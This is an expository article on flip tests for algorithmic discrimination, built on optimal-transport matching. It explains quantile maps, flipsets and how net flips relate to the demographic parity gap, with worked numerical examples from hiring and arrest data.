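# Flip tests for algorithmic discrimination using optimal transport: matching people across groups on one feature and on many

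## What a flip test asks, and the ideas it needs

A flip test is a way to check an automated decision system for discrimination. The auditor takes a person from one group, finds a comparable person in another group, and compares the system's decisions about them. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that should not drive the decision. If the two decisions differ, the decision has flipped, and the auditor has a case to investigate. The main difficulty is deciding who counts as comparable. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) finds comparable people using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible.

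The running example is a hiring model with two inputs, hair length and years of work experience. Sex is not an input, but an auditor who suspects bias can still ask whether the model would have decided differently about each woman had she been a man. The artificial data come from *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley. In these data, women average 5 years of experience and men 11, women have longer hair, and past hiring depended on experience alone. Candidates needed a little over ten years of experience to have an even chance of being hired, so the employer hired men at a much higher rate.

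### Why changing the recorded sex is not enough

Changing "female" to "male" in a woman's record and running the model again cannot reveal discrimination by this hiring model, because sex is not one of its inputs. Every woman gets the same decision twice, so the model passes automatically. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, explain that leaving out the protected attribute ("fairness through unawareness") gives little protection because other features often encode it redundantly. Lipton and colleagues describe the extreme case. If some function $g$ recovers the protected attribute $z$ from the other features $x$, then any rule $f(x, z)$ makes the same decisions as $f(x, g(x))$, which does not take $z$ as an input.

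In real data, other features usually reveal less about a person's group, but even a weak link can be enough to affect decisions. Lipton and colleagues took records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science and added artificial bias against women. The other features predicted gender only a little better than guessing. They then applied a training method meant to even out admission rates without using gender at decision time. The method changed 43 admissions to rejections, including those of five women whose other features were more typical of men.

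Changing the recorded attribute can also mislead when the model uses it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes an insurer that prices policies by predicted accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else.

For example, let $u$ be a driver's aggression, let $a$ be 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and let $x = u + a$ measure the preference for red. A price of $x - a$ equals $u$, so it charges people only for their driving. A member of the group with $u = 3$ has $x = 4$ and pays 3. If we change $a$ to 0 but leave $x$ at 4, the price rises to 4, so the check reports discrimination where there is none. If the price is $x$ instead, changing $a$ has no effect and the check passes, yet members of the group pay one unit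 more than other people who drive the same way. Both mistakes happen because the check changes $a$ and leaves $x$ fixed, when a driver who belonged to the other group would probably have had a different car too.

An auditor could change a person's group and hold all else equal (*ceteris paribus*), or also change everything that goes with the group (*mutatis mutandis*). *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) uses surgery during childbirth in the United States as an example, where Black mothers tend to have smaller babies. With all else equal, a Black mother's counterpart is a mother from outside that group whose baby weighs the same. With the weight adjusted, her counterpart is a mother from outside the group whose baby ranks the same in weight within that mother's own group as the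 Black mother's baby does among babies of Black mothers.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues argue for the adjusted comparison. But if doctors look only at weight and apply one rule to every mother, the equal-weight comparison shows no difference, while the adjusted comparison shows one that weight fully explains. Somebody then has to judge whether weight is a good enough reason for the difference. Flip tests based on transport make the adjusted comparison, so they also require this judgment.

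### Group criteria and the harm they can miss

Here $x$ denotes a person's features and $h(x)$ the model's decision, which is 1 for the favourable outcome (a job offer) and 0 for the other. A model with two possible outputs is called a binary classifier. It is a black box if the auditor can submit any $x$ and see $h(x)$ but cannot inspect the formula or code that produces it. $S$ denotes the protected attribute. Group 0 contains the people under examination, here women, and their counterparts come from group 1, here men.

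The simplest group criterion is demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

$$P(h(X) = 1 \mid S = 0) = P(h(X) = 1 \mid S = 1).$$

If a model hires 30 of 100 women and 27 of 100 men, the demographic parity gap is 3 percentage points. A related measure divides the men's rate by the women's, which gives 0.9. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) adapted this ratio from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80% rule", under which 0.8 or less is a warning sign.

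Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two counts. A model can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. And if the true outcome, such as repaying a loan, is more common in one group, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. They proposed equalized odds instead, which requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome $Y$:

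$$P(h(X) = 1 \mid S = 0, Y = y) = P(h(X) = 1 \mid S = 1, Y = y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Suppose 50 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men are qualified, and the model hires 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in each group. Equalized odds holds exactly, but the model hires 45 women and 66 men, so the demographic parity gap is 21 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires only the hiring rates among the qualified to match.

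All of these are averages over a whole group, which can hide how a model treats individuals. Lipton and colleagues trained their hiring model with a method that brings the hiring rates of men and women closer together without taking sex as an input. The rates came out nearly equal because the model rewarded long hair. It rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, because their hair was short. When Black and colleagues repeated the exercise with 10,000 test cases of each sex, the model hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women. An auditor with only those two figures would have had little reason to look further.

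*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a starker example. Race (black or white) and gender (male or female) are independent and evenly split, and a classifier accepts exactly the black men and the white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women. Methods meant to produce fair models can leave the same kind of gap. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which several common methods met their group constraints but substantially violated them for intersectional subgroups.

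Kearns and colleagues address this problem by checking a very large family of subgroups at once. They proved that doing so is computationally hard in the worst case, although standard learning algorithms can often do it in practice. Their subgroups are combinations of protected attributes, so they don't include "women with short hair" unless hair length counts as protected. A flip test needs no list of subgroups in advance, because the auditor first finds the people whose decisions flip and then looks at what they have in common.

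### Between group statistics and counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair to an individual if its prediction for that person has the same distribution in the actual world and in a world where the person belonged to a different group. Only variables that do not causally depend on the protected attribute stay fixed between the two worlds. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) instead describes the standard as an unchanged decision "provided all other attributes remain constant", which is the all-else-equal comparison.

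Working out what would have changed requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and an unobserved noise term. Black and colleagues point out that auditors often have no such model, and that an inaccurate one can lead them to the wrong conclusion.

Their test needs only data and the model's decisions, as group statistics do, but it gives a result for each person. It replaces the causal equations with a measure of how different two people are, which is still a substantial assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes that counterfactual fairness has no clear meaning until someone chooses which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. In a flip test, the distance measure determines much of that choice.

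Researchers dispute how far apart the two ends of this range are. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, showed that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence. Rosenblatt proposed a more concrete goal, preserving the order of individuals within each group. Matching people on a single feature also starts from that order.

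### Distribution functions, quantiles and transport maps

The distribution function $F(v)$ gives the share of a group with a value of $v$ or less. If five women have 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 years of experience, three of them have 5 years or less, so the women's distribution function gives $F_0(5) = 0.6$. The quantile function $F^{-1}$ turns a share $u$ back into a value, the smallest $v$ with $F(v) \geq u$, so $F_0^{-1}(0.6) = 5$. For five men with 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 years, the men's quantile function gives $F_1^{-1}(0.6) = 11$ for the same share.

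A transport map $T$ moves every member of group 0 so that the moved group has exactly the distribution of group 1. The point where a person lands is her counterpart. Mathematicians write the requirement as $T_{\#}\mu_0 = \mu_1$, where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the two groups' feature distributions, and call $T_{\#}\mu_0$ the pushforward of $\mu_0$. In full, for every set $B$ of feature values,

$$P(T(X) \in B \mid S = 0) = P(X \in B \mid S = 1).$$

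Adding 6 years to each woman's experience gives 8, 10, 11, 12 and 14. The average now matches the men's, but this is not a transport map because two of the five men have 9 years or less and only one of the moved women does. Sending 2 to 7, 4 to 9, 5 to 11, 6 to 13 and 8 to 15 does meet the condition. So does the reverse order, which sends 2 to 15, 4 to 13, 5 to 11, 6 to 9 and 8 to 7. All 120 one-to-one pairings give the moved women the same distribution as the men, so the condition does not determine which woman is matched with which man.

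The choice of pairing affects who flips. Suppose the model hires anyone with at least 10 years of experience, which none of the women have. If the pairing keeps the women in order of experience, those with 5, 6 and 8 years have counterparts whom the model hires, so those three flip. If it reverses the order, the women with 2, 4 and 5 years flip instead. Three women flip either way, but not the same three, so a claim about a particular woman is only as strong as the reason for her pairing. Black and colleagues choose the map with the lowest total cost, where the cost measures how different each person is from her counterpart. They reason that a difference in treatment is weak evidence of discrimination unless the two people are similar.

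### From repairing data to testing models

Researchers first used transport in this field to remove unfairness. Black and colleagues trace their idea to a 2012 proposal by Cynthia Dwork and others to transport one group onto another and then require similar treatment for similar people in the transformed data. In a 2015 paper, Feldman and colleagues changed the training data, replacing each person's value with the value of the same rank in a "median" distribution lying between the groups. In their invented example, women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750, each two standard deviations above their group's mean, both end up with 625.

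With several features, Feldman and colleagues repaired each one separately. If experience and test scores rise together among men but not among women, each repaired feature has the same distribution in both groups, but the combination still reveals group membership. To avoid this, Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) moved all the features jointly in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, which later papers often cite as Gordaliza and colleagues (2019). Their target is the Wasserstein barycenter, the distribution with the smallest average squared transport distance to the groups, which *Matching Code and Law* (2017) had also used. Once both groups share one distribution, any classifier that uses only the repaired data satisfies demographic parity.

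A flip test uses the same mathematics to query a model. It moves one group all the way onto the other and gives the moved points to the model, leaving the model and its training data unchanged. Because those points follow the real distribution of group 1, the model's outputs should resemble its behaviour in normal use. Black and colleagues presented the method, FlipTest, in Barcelona in January 2020 at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* (Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) lists six recent papers that apply optimal transport to fairness, and describes only FlipTest as a technique for uncovering discrimination. Work on repair has also continued, for instance in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) and, for models that predict a number, in *Counterfactually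 Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026).

In the audit Black and colleagues describe, the auditors may have helped build the model or may be outsiders with concerns about it. They can query the model but need no access to its internals. They need feature records from both groups, labeled by group, to build a map between them. Ideally the team includes a domain expert who also knows the people the model affects and can judge, for example, whether years of experience are a fair criterion for a particular job.

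Black and colleagues also assume that the people who trained the model are not trying to evade a finding of discrimination. Feldman and colleagues similarly assume, for their repair, that the employer is not using the protected attribute while denying it. This limits the flip test, because a builder acting in bad faith could give the auditor a different model from the one in use, and no choice of transport map would reveal the switch.

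## Matching people on one feature: the quantile map

Many pairings turn the women's distribution of experience into the men's, and a flip test must use one. When people differ on a single feature, the usual choice is to match people of equal rank. For example, suppose a PhD programme must choose between two students from equivalent universities that grade differently. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, argue that if the universities differ because of their environments and not their students, the programme should look at each student's position within their own university. Two students in the top 5% should then have the same chance, whatever their raw grades. The quantile map converts a grade from one university into the grade with the same rank at the other.

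### Building the map

Take a member of group 0 with value $x$. The first step is to find her rank in her own group, $u = F_0(x)$. The second step is to read off the value at that rank in group 1, which is $F_1^{-1}(u)$. As a single function, the map is

$$T(x) = F_1^{-1}(F_0(x)).$$

In the earlier example of five women and five men, the quantile map keeps the women in order of experience, matching those with 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 years to men with 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 years, respectively.

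*From structural to optimal transport counterfactuals* (De Lara, 2022) uses height as an example. The counterpart of a 190 cm man is a 176 cm woman, not a woman of his own height.

The quantile map is a transport map whenever no two members of group 0 share the same value. Their ranks are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and group 1's quantile function turns evenly spread ranks into exactly group 1's distribution.

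Now suppose that scores in group 0 follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and scores in group 1 follow one with mean 60 and standard deviation 20. Someone's rank in a normal distribution depends only on how many standard deviations they are from the mean, so the map keeps that number the same:

$$T(x) = 60 + 2(x - 50).$$

| Score in group 0 | Share of group 0 at or below it | Counterpart's score | Change |
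|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 7% | 30 | −5 |
| 40 | 16% | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 60 | +10 |
| 55 | 69% | 70 | +15 |
| 65 | 93% | 90 | +25 |

Group 1 scores 10 points higher on average and its scores are more spread out, so the map stretches the scores as well as shifting them. The 16% of group 0 who score below 40 have counterparts who score lower than they do. A model with a low enough cut-off can therefore favour some members of group 0 over their counterparts, even though group 0 has the lower average.

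### Why matching equal ranks costs least

Take two members of group 0 with values $x < x'$ and two members of group 1 with values $y < y'$. The ordered pairing matches $x$ with $y$ and $x'$ with $y'$. The crossed pairing matches $x$ with $y'$ and $x'$ with $y$. When we subtract the squared distances of the ordered pairing from those of the crossed one, all the squares cancel and only products remain:

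$$(x-y')^2 + (x'-y)^2 - (x-y)^2 - (x'-y')^2 = 2(x'-x)(y'-y).$$

Both factors on the right are positive, so the crossed pairing always has a higher cost. If a pairing of two whole groups contains a crossing, swapping the two counterparts lowers the cost. There are finitely many pairings, so the swaps must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a pairing with no crossings. That pairing matches the lowest value with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.

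For the five women and five men, the fully reversed pairing has a total squared distance of 296. Swapping the counterparts of the women with 2 and 8 years lowers the total by $2 \times 6 \times 8 = 96$, and swapping those of the women with 4 and 6 years lowers it by another $2 \times 2 \times 4 = 16$. The result is 184, the total for matching equal ranks.

The argument works for any cost that is a convex function of the difference between two people, not only the squared difference. Convex means that each further unit of distance adds at least as much to the cost as the one before. Kamenetsky (2026) proves this by uncrossing in *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching*. If each further unit adds strictly more, matching equal ranks is the only optimum, as Peyré (2025) shows in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*. Black and colleagues squared the $L_1$ distance, which is the sum of the absolute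 differences on each feature. With one feature, this is the squared difference, so their cost also leads to the quantile map.

The absolute difference is convex, but it grows by the same amount with each extra unit of distance, so other pairings can tie with the ordered one. A tie could change who flips in an audit, as in this small case of an example in Peyré's book. Four members of group 0 have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four members of group 1 have 3, 4, 5 and 6. Matching equal ranks moves everyone by 2, a total of 8. Leaving 3 and 4 where they are and sending 1 to 5 and 2 to 6 also totals 8. If the model accepts values of 5 or more, the people at 3 and 4 flip under the first pairing and the people at 1 and 2 flip under the second. Squared distance breaks the tie, with totals of 16 for the first pairing and 32 for the second.

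Costs that grow more and more slowly with distance lead to a different map. When the cost is the square root of the distance, the second pairing costs 4 and the ordered one about 5.7, so the lowest-cost pairing no longer keeps people in order. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes that optimal transport behaves very differently under such costs. An auditor who chose one could no longer explain the matches by rank.

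Carnegie Mellon University's *Statistical OT Lecture 3* proves the case of absolute difference without any swaps. A pair straddles a value $t$ if one person is at or below $t$ and the other is above. Under any pairing, the share of pairs that straddle $t$ is at least $|F_0(t) - F_1(t)|$, the difference between the two groups' shares at or below $t$. The ordered pairing reaches this minimum for every $t$ at once, since two pairs that straddled $t$ in opposite directions would cross. It therefore gives the smallest possible average absolute difference between partners, which equals the area between the two distribution functions. If a model accepts everyone above a single cut-off, the pairs that straddle the cut-off are the ones that flip, so the ordered pairing also produces the fewest possible flips.

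An auditor can also derive the quantile map without using a transport cost. Suppose a transport map $T$ never reverses the order of two people. Everyone at or below $x$ then lands at or below $T(x)$, and everyone above $x$ lands at or above it. For continuous distributions, the share of group 1 at or below $T(x)$ must therefore equal $F_0(x)$, which determines $T(x)$. *The entropic regularization of the Monge problem on the real line* (2017) states the exact result that any two non-decreasing transport maps agree except on a set of people whose total share is zero.

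### What an auditor can explain

The map fits on one graph, with a person's own value on the horizontal axis and the counterpart's on the vertical. An auditor can explain each result in a sentence: "You scored 55, which is higher than 69% of your group, and the same position in the other group corresponds to a score of 70." Anyone with both groups' sorted scores can check this by counting.

Measuring experience in months instead of years, or income on a logarithmic scale, doesn't change anyone's rank, so every person keeps the same counterpart. Whoever explains the map therefore doesn't have to defend a choice of units. Peyré shows that matching equal ranks stays optimal after any strictly increasing change of scale. With several features, however, changing the units of one can change who is matched with whom.

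For continuous features the map also has an exact inverse, $T^{-1}(y) = F_0^{-1}(F_1(y))$, so starting from group 1 gives the same pairs as starting from group 0. In the example with normal scores, the inverse is $50 + (y - 60)/2$, which sends 70 back to 55. With three groups, mapping from A to B and then to C gives the same counterpart as mapping directly from A to C, because the rank stays the same at each step. De Lara and Ganassali point out that optimal-transport maps on several features do not have this property in general. They also compare three standard ways of extending the quantile map to several features, all of which agree when there is only one feature.

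### Estimating the map from records

In practice the auditor has samples from the two groups, not their exact distributions. If the samples are the same size, the auditor sorts both and matches the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Kamenetsky used this method to solve a problem with a million points in 0.11 seconds on a small two-core machine. Exact matching of 8,000 points on two features took 11.5 seconds on the same machine.

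When the groups differ in size, some people have to be matched to more than one counterpart. Suppose the five women are matched to three men, with 7, 11 and 15 years of experience. Each woman stands for a fifth of her group and each man for a third of his. The woman with 4 years covers the ranks from 0.2 to 0.4, and the man with 7 years covers the ranks up to 0.333. An exact match therefore gives her a two-thirds chance of being matched to the man with 7 years and a one-third chance of being matched to the man with 11.

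The formula $F_1^{-1}(F_0(x))$ avoids the split by using only the top of her range, 0.4, which gives 11. If the model hires people with 10 years or more, she counts as one flip under the formula and a third of a flip under the exact match. The difference matters in small samples, but in large ones each person covers such a narrow range of ranks that few splits affect the decision.

The map also works for people outside the sample, unlike an exact matching of two samples. If a new woman with 5.5 years of experience applies, the auditor can interpolate linearly between the sorted pairs. Because 5 goes to 11 and 6 goes to 13, she goes to 12. Fernandes Machado and colleagues count this as an advantage of transport on one feature, since the auditor does not have to recalculate anything for new people. Interpolation only works within the range of the data. For a woman outside that range, such as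 one with 1 year or 20, the auditor must either use the man with the least or most experience or extrapolate.

The estimate is least reliable where group 1 has few people. Peyré notes that where a distribution is thin, its quantile function is steep, so a small error in rank becomes a large error in value. For large independent samples of sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$, the standard error of the estimated counterpart is approximately

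$$\frac{1}{f_1(T(x))}\sqrt{u(1-u)\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right)},$$

where $u = F_0(x)$ and $f_1$ is the density of group 1, which measures how crowded group 1 is near the counterpart.

In the example with normal scores and 500 people in each group, someone who scores 55 has a counterpart at 70, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Someone who scores 75 has a counterpart at 110, with a larger standard error of about 5.7 points because only about three of the 500 people in group 0 score above 75. With 50 people in each group, the standard error at 55 rises to about 5.2 points. With samples this small, the auditor can't say with any confidence whether a person flips if their counterpart is within a few points of the model's cut-off.

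Thin regions can also lie in the middle of a distribution. If a company's male applicants are either recent graduates or managers with long careers, two women with almost the same experience can have very different counterparts, because one is matched to a man just below the gap in experience and the other to a man just above it. More data would locate this jump in the quantile map more precisely but would not remove it.

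### Ties and categories

Everything so far assumes that people have different values. Many features in real records are counts, bands or yes/no answers, so many people tie. De Lara and Ganassali give an extreme case in which everyone in group 0 has the same value and group 1 is split evenly between two values. No transport map exists in this case, because a function must send everyone in group 0 to the same place.

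The solution is to split tied people at random. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, work through a case with a yes/no feature. Suppose the feature is a university degree, which 50% of men and 40% of women have. To give the women the men's distribution, the map must move 10% of all women from "no degree" to "degree". Since 60% of women have no degree, a randomly chosen one in six of them gets a counterpart with a degree. All other women keep their value.

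The general rule is to give each value a range of ranks and draw each person's rank at random from the range for their value. Suppose 50% of women have no degree, 30% have a bachelor's degree and 20% have a master's, while the men's shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. Women with no degree cover the ranks from 0 to 0.5. Men with no degree cover only 0 to 0.3, so 60% of these women still have no degree after matching and 40% move up to a bachelor's. Women with a bachelor's degree cover the ranks from 0.5 to 0.8, and a third of them move up to a master's.

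Random splitting limits what an auditor can tell an individual. In the yes/no example, one in six women without a degree receives a counterpart with one, but nothing in the data distinguishes these women from the rest, and two runs of the same test will choose different women. Plečko and Meinshausen, who wanted to repair data for a classifier, found that averaging doesn't help them, since every woman without a degree then gets the value one sixth and the classifier has to accept or reject them all. An auditor can use the average, because a report can state that each woman without a degree has a one-in-six chance of a counterpart with one, but it should not name the women one random draw picked.

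The inverse map has the same loss. Starting from the men, one in five of those with a degree is matched to someone without one. Both figures describe the same 10% of the population, but neither direction gives each person one definite partner.

Some ties come from how the data was recorded. If an employer stores experience as "0 to 5 years" and "over 5 years", everyone in the same band ties, although their true experience differs. Plečko and Meinshausen illustrate this with a continuous variable, which distinguishes everyone, and a second variable that records only whether the first is positive. The second variable only places each person somewhere in a wide range of ranks. Auditors should use the original figures when they can get them.

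Unordered categories, such as job sectors, have no ranks. One option, which Plečko and Meinshausen describe, is to order the categories by how often reference-group members in each have the favourable outcome. The other is to treat every change of category as equally large. This keeps as many people as possible in their own category but often doesn't determine which category each of the others moves to, so two auditors can follow the same rule and reach different pairings.

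### The assumption that people keep their rank

The quantile map matches each person with whoever holds the same rank in the other group. To treat that counterpart as who the person would have been in the other group, the auditor must also assume that people would have kept their rank. Plečko and Meinshausen call this the quantile preservation assumption, and give the example of a woman who does better than 60% of the women and so would have done better than 60% of the men had she been a man. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) proves that, under an assumption of this kind, and among people with the same background characteristics, a person's counterfactual value is the one at the same quantile of the other group. Comparing only people with the same background leads to conditional quantile maps, which match several features one after another.

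No data can test the assumption, because each person appears in only one group. The records of women and men would be the same whether women would have kept their ranks, reversed them or shuffled them at random. Plečko and Meinshausen say the assumption is not testable, "not even in principle", but offer several reasons to accept it.

Matching people by rank changes them as little as possible overall, and changes nobody when the two groups have identical distributions. These are good reasons to prefer the map as a convention, but they don't show that it describes what would have happened. Another reason is that much of what puts someone high or low in their group, such as genes or upbringing, might have been the same had they been born a different sex. How true this is depends on the feature, and it is easier to believe of height than of salary.

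The quantile map can fail on a feature such as years of work experience. Suppose one woman has 5 years of experience because she spent 6 years at home with children, and another has 6 years and never took a break. Had they been men, perhaps neither would have taken a break, and the first would have had 11 years and the second 6. The quantile map keeps the two women in their original order even though this would reverse it. In the example of five women and five men, it matches the first to a man with 11 years and the second to a man with 13.

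The ranks also depend on whom the auditor counts. A woman who is better qualified than 60% of the female applicants may be better qualified than 80% of all women in her profession, if less qualified women rarely apply. If she were a man, her rank among male applicants would depend on which men apply. The choice of pool is therefore part of the assumption, and an audit should state which pool it uses.

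If the assumption is wrong, claims about individuals no longer hold, but the overall comparison is still valid. Every transport map gives the moved group the distribution of group 1, so the model accepts the same share of counterparts whichever map is used. Plečko and Meinshausen find the same for their repair method, which still satisfies demographic parity when the assumption is false, as long as no feature is exempt from the repair.

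The grades example also assumes that the two universities have equally strong students. If the first admits stronger ones, equal ranks no longer mean equal ability, and matching the top 5% at one with the top 5% at the other unfairly penalizes the first university's students for having stronger classmates. Whether the matching in a flip test is fair similarly depends on why the two groups differ on the feature, which we can't determine from the two lists of values.

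## Running the test: flipsets and what their sizes mean

Once the auditor has a transport map, the rest of a flip test consists of querying the model and counting. The flipset contains every member of group 0 whose decision differs from her counterpart's. The positive flipset contains the people the model accepts while rejecting their counterparts. The negative flipset contains those it rejects while accepting their counterparts. In symbols,

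$$F^+ = \{x : h(x) > h(T(x))\}, \qquad F^- = \{x : h(x) < h(T(x))\}.$$

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the direction. The flipset will consist of members of group 0, so group 0 should be the group whose treatment is in question.
2. Map each member of group 0 to her counterpart.
3. Submit both of them to the model and record the two decisions. If the model takes the protected attribute as an input, submit the counterpart with group 1's value.
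4. Count the positive and negative flips and divide each count by the size of group 0.

Net flips are the positive share minus the negative share, and gross flips are the sum of the two. In the example of five women and five men, matching by rank puts three women in the negative flipset and none in the positive one, so net flips are −60% and gross flips are 60%.

The auditor also has to check which output is favourable. In a hiring model, 1 usually means an offer, but in a tool that predicts crime it often means high risk. The police audits by Black and colleagues use the second coding, so their "positive" flipset contains the people the model disfavours. Below, "positive" always means favoured.

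### Why net flips equal the demographic parity gap

Let $a$ be the share of group 0 that the model accepts, $b$ the share whose counterparts it accepts, and $c$ the share for whom it accepts both. The positive flipset consists of the people in $a$ who are not in $c$, so its share is $a - c$. The share of the negative flipset is $b - c$ for the same reason. When we subtract one from the other, $c$ cancels:

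$$(a - c) - (b - c) = a - b.$$

Because the counterparts have group 1's distribution, $b$ is also the share of group 1 that the model accepts. Net flips are therefore

$$P(h(X) = 1 \mid S = 0) - P(h(X) = 1 \mid S = 1),$$

which is the demographic parity gap.

Black and colleagues proved that, for two samples of the same size and an exact optimal-transport map, the two flipsets have equal size exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity. *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications* (De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes, 2021) extended the result to whole distributions and to any map that turns group 0's distribution into group 1's. Neither proof uses the transport cost, which is why three of the five women flipped whichever way they were paired.

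An auditor who already knows the two acceptance rates therefore learns nothing from net flips. If a report lists both a parity gap of 10 points and net flips of 10%, the two figures are the same piece of evidence.

Of $a$, $b$ and $c$, only $c$ depends on the map. The map therefore affects the gross flips, which equal $a + b - 2c$, and it also determines who flips. Since $c$ is at most the smaller of $a$ and $b$, and at least the larger of $0$ and $a + b - 1$, gross flips must lie between $|a - b|$ and the smaller of $a + b$ and $2 - a - b$.

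For the hiring model that accepted 30% of the women and 27% of the men, gross flips could range from 3% to 57%. Black and colleagues used a neural network to approximate the optimal-transport map. Among 10,000 women, they found 1,215 whom the model favoured over their counterparts and 715 whom it disfavoured, so gross flips were 19.3%. In a control test with a model that could not treat the two groups differently, the same method produced 315 flips in 10,000. Most of the 1,930 flips in the hiring audit are therefore unlikely to be noise, and the near-equal hiring rates had hidden them.

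A dishonest auditor could also exploit the freedom to choose $c$. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) shows that a model satisfies demographic parity if it produces no flips under some exact matching. It also shows that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, some exact matching produces no flips, such as one that pairs accepted people with accepted people and rejected people with rejected people.

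The flipset can depend heavily on the matching, as it does for the classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women. If we match each woman with a man of her own race, every woman flips, half of them in each direction. If we match white women with black men and black women with white men, nobody flips. Both matchings are exact, because half of the women and half of the men are black.

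The 2021 paper warns that practitioners could use such matchings to make a discriminatory model look fair, and argues that they must always be able to justify their matching. A sensible precaution is to choose the map and write down the reason for it before querying the model.

### One feature and one cut-off

In the earlier example with normal scores, the quantile map was $T(x) = 60 + 2(x - 50)$. With a pass mark of 60, 15.9% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 pass, a gap of 34.1 percentage points.

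A member of group 0 has a passing counterpart if $60 + 2(x - 50) \geq 60$, which means she scores at least 50. She herself passes only if she scores at least 60, so the people who flip are those who score at least 50 but below 60. They make up 34.1% of group 0, and all of them are in the negative flipset.

With a pass mark of 30, the flips go the other way, and 97.7% of group 0 passes compared with 93.3% of group 1. The people in group 0 who score from 30 up to 35 pass while their counterparts fail, and they account for the whole gap of 4.4 percentage points.

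When a model accepts everyone above a single cut-off on one feature and the auditor matches people by rank, all flips go in the same direction. Rank matching keeps people in order, so the people whose counterparts pass are everyone above some score. The people who flip are those between that score and the model's cut-off, so gross flips equal the size of the parity gap. The test also identifies who is affected (here, people slightly above their group's average), but the total number of flips adds no information beyond the parity gap.

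With one feature, flips can go both ways if the rule isn't a single cut-off. Suppose an employer accepts only scores from 55 to 75 because it believes higher scorers soon leave. It accepts 30.2% of group 0 and 37.2% of group 1, a gap of 7 points. Members of group 0 who score between 47.5 and 57.5 have counterparts who are accepted. The negative flipset is therefore those who score from 47.5 up to 55 (29.0% of group 0), and the positive flipset is those who score above 57.5 and up to 75 (22.0%). The net figure is still −7 points, but 51% of group 0 flips.

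A model can also use the protected attribute openly and produce no flips. If the pass mark is 50 for group 0 and 60 for group 1, everyone in group 0 who passes has a counterpart who passes, and half of each group passes. But someone who scores 55 passes if they are in group 0 and fails if they are in group 1. A flip test with this map cannot detect this difference in treatment. Whether the difference is fair depends on why the groups' scores differ.

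### Arrest counts

Black and colleagues built an example with a single feature, the number of prior arrests, to show what their test adds. They drew 10,000 people from each of two groups, $S$ and $S'$. The chance of having $k$ arrests is $\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^k$ in $S$ and $\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k+1}$ in $S'$, so the average is three arrests in $S$ and one in $S'$. The model labels people with no arrests low risk and people with two or more high risk. People with exactly one arrest get either label with equal probability.

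In $S$, 56.25% have two or more arrests and 18.75% have one, so the model labels $56.25 + 9.375 = 65.6\%$ high risk. In $S'$ both shares are 25%, so it labels 37.5% high risk. The gap is 28.1 percentage points, or about 2,812 people in 10,000.

The exact map from $S$ to $S'$ matches people by rank and splits ties at random. People in $S$ with one arrest hold the ranks from 0.25 to 0.4375. Everyone in $S'$ up to rank 0.5 has no arrests, so each person in $S$ with one arrest is matched to someone with none. Continuing up the ranks gives the following table.

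| Arrests in $S$ | Share of $S$ | Counterpart's arrests in $S'$ | Share of $S$ that flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 18.8% | 0 | 9.4% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 0 (44% of them) or 1 (56%) | 10.2% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 1 (84%) or 2 (16%) | 3.3% |
| 5 or more | 23.7% | 2 or more | 0% |

The last column adds up to 28.1%. In every flip, the model labels the member of $S$ high risk and the counterpart low risk. With their learned map, Black and colleagues counted 2,572 such flips and none in the other direction. Their count is 240 below the exact figure. Random sampling would rarely move it by more than about 140, so most of the shortfall probably comes from the learned map.

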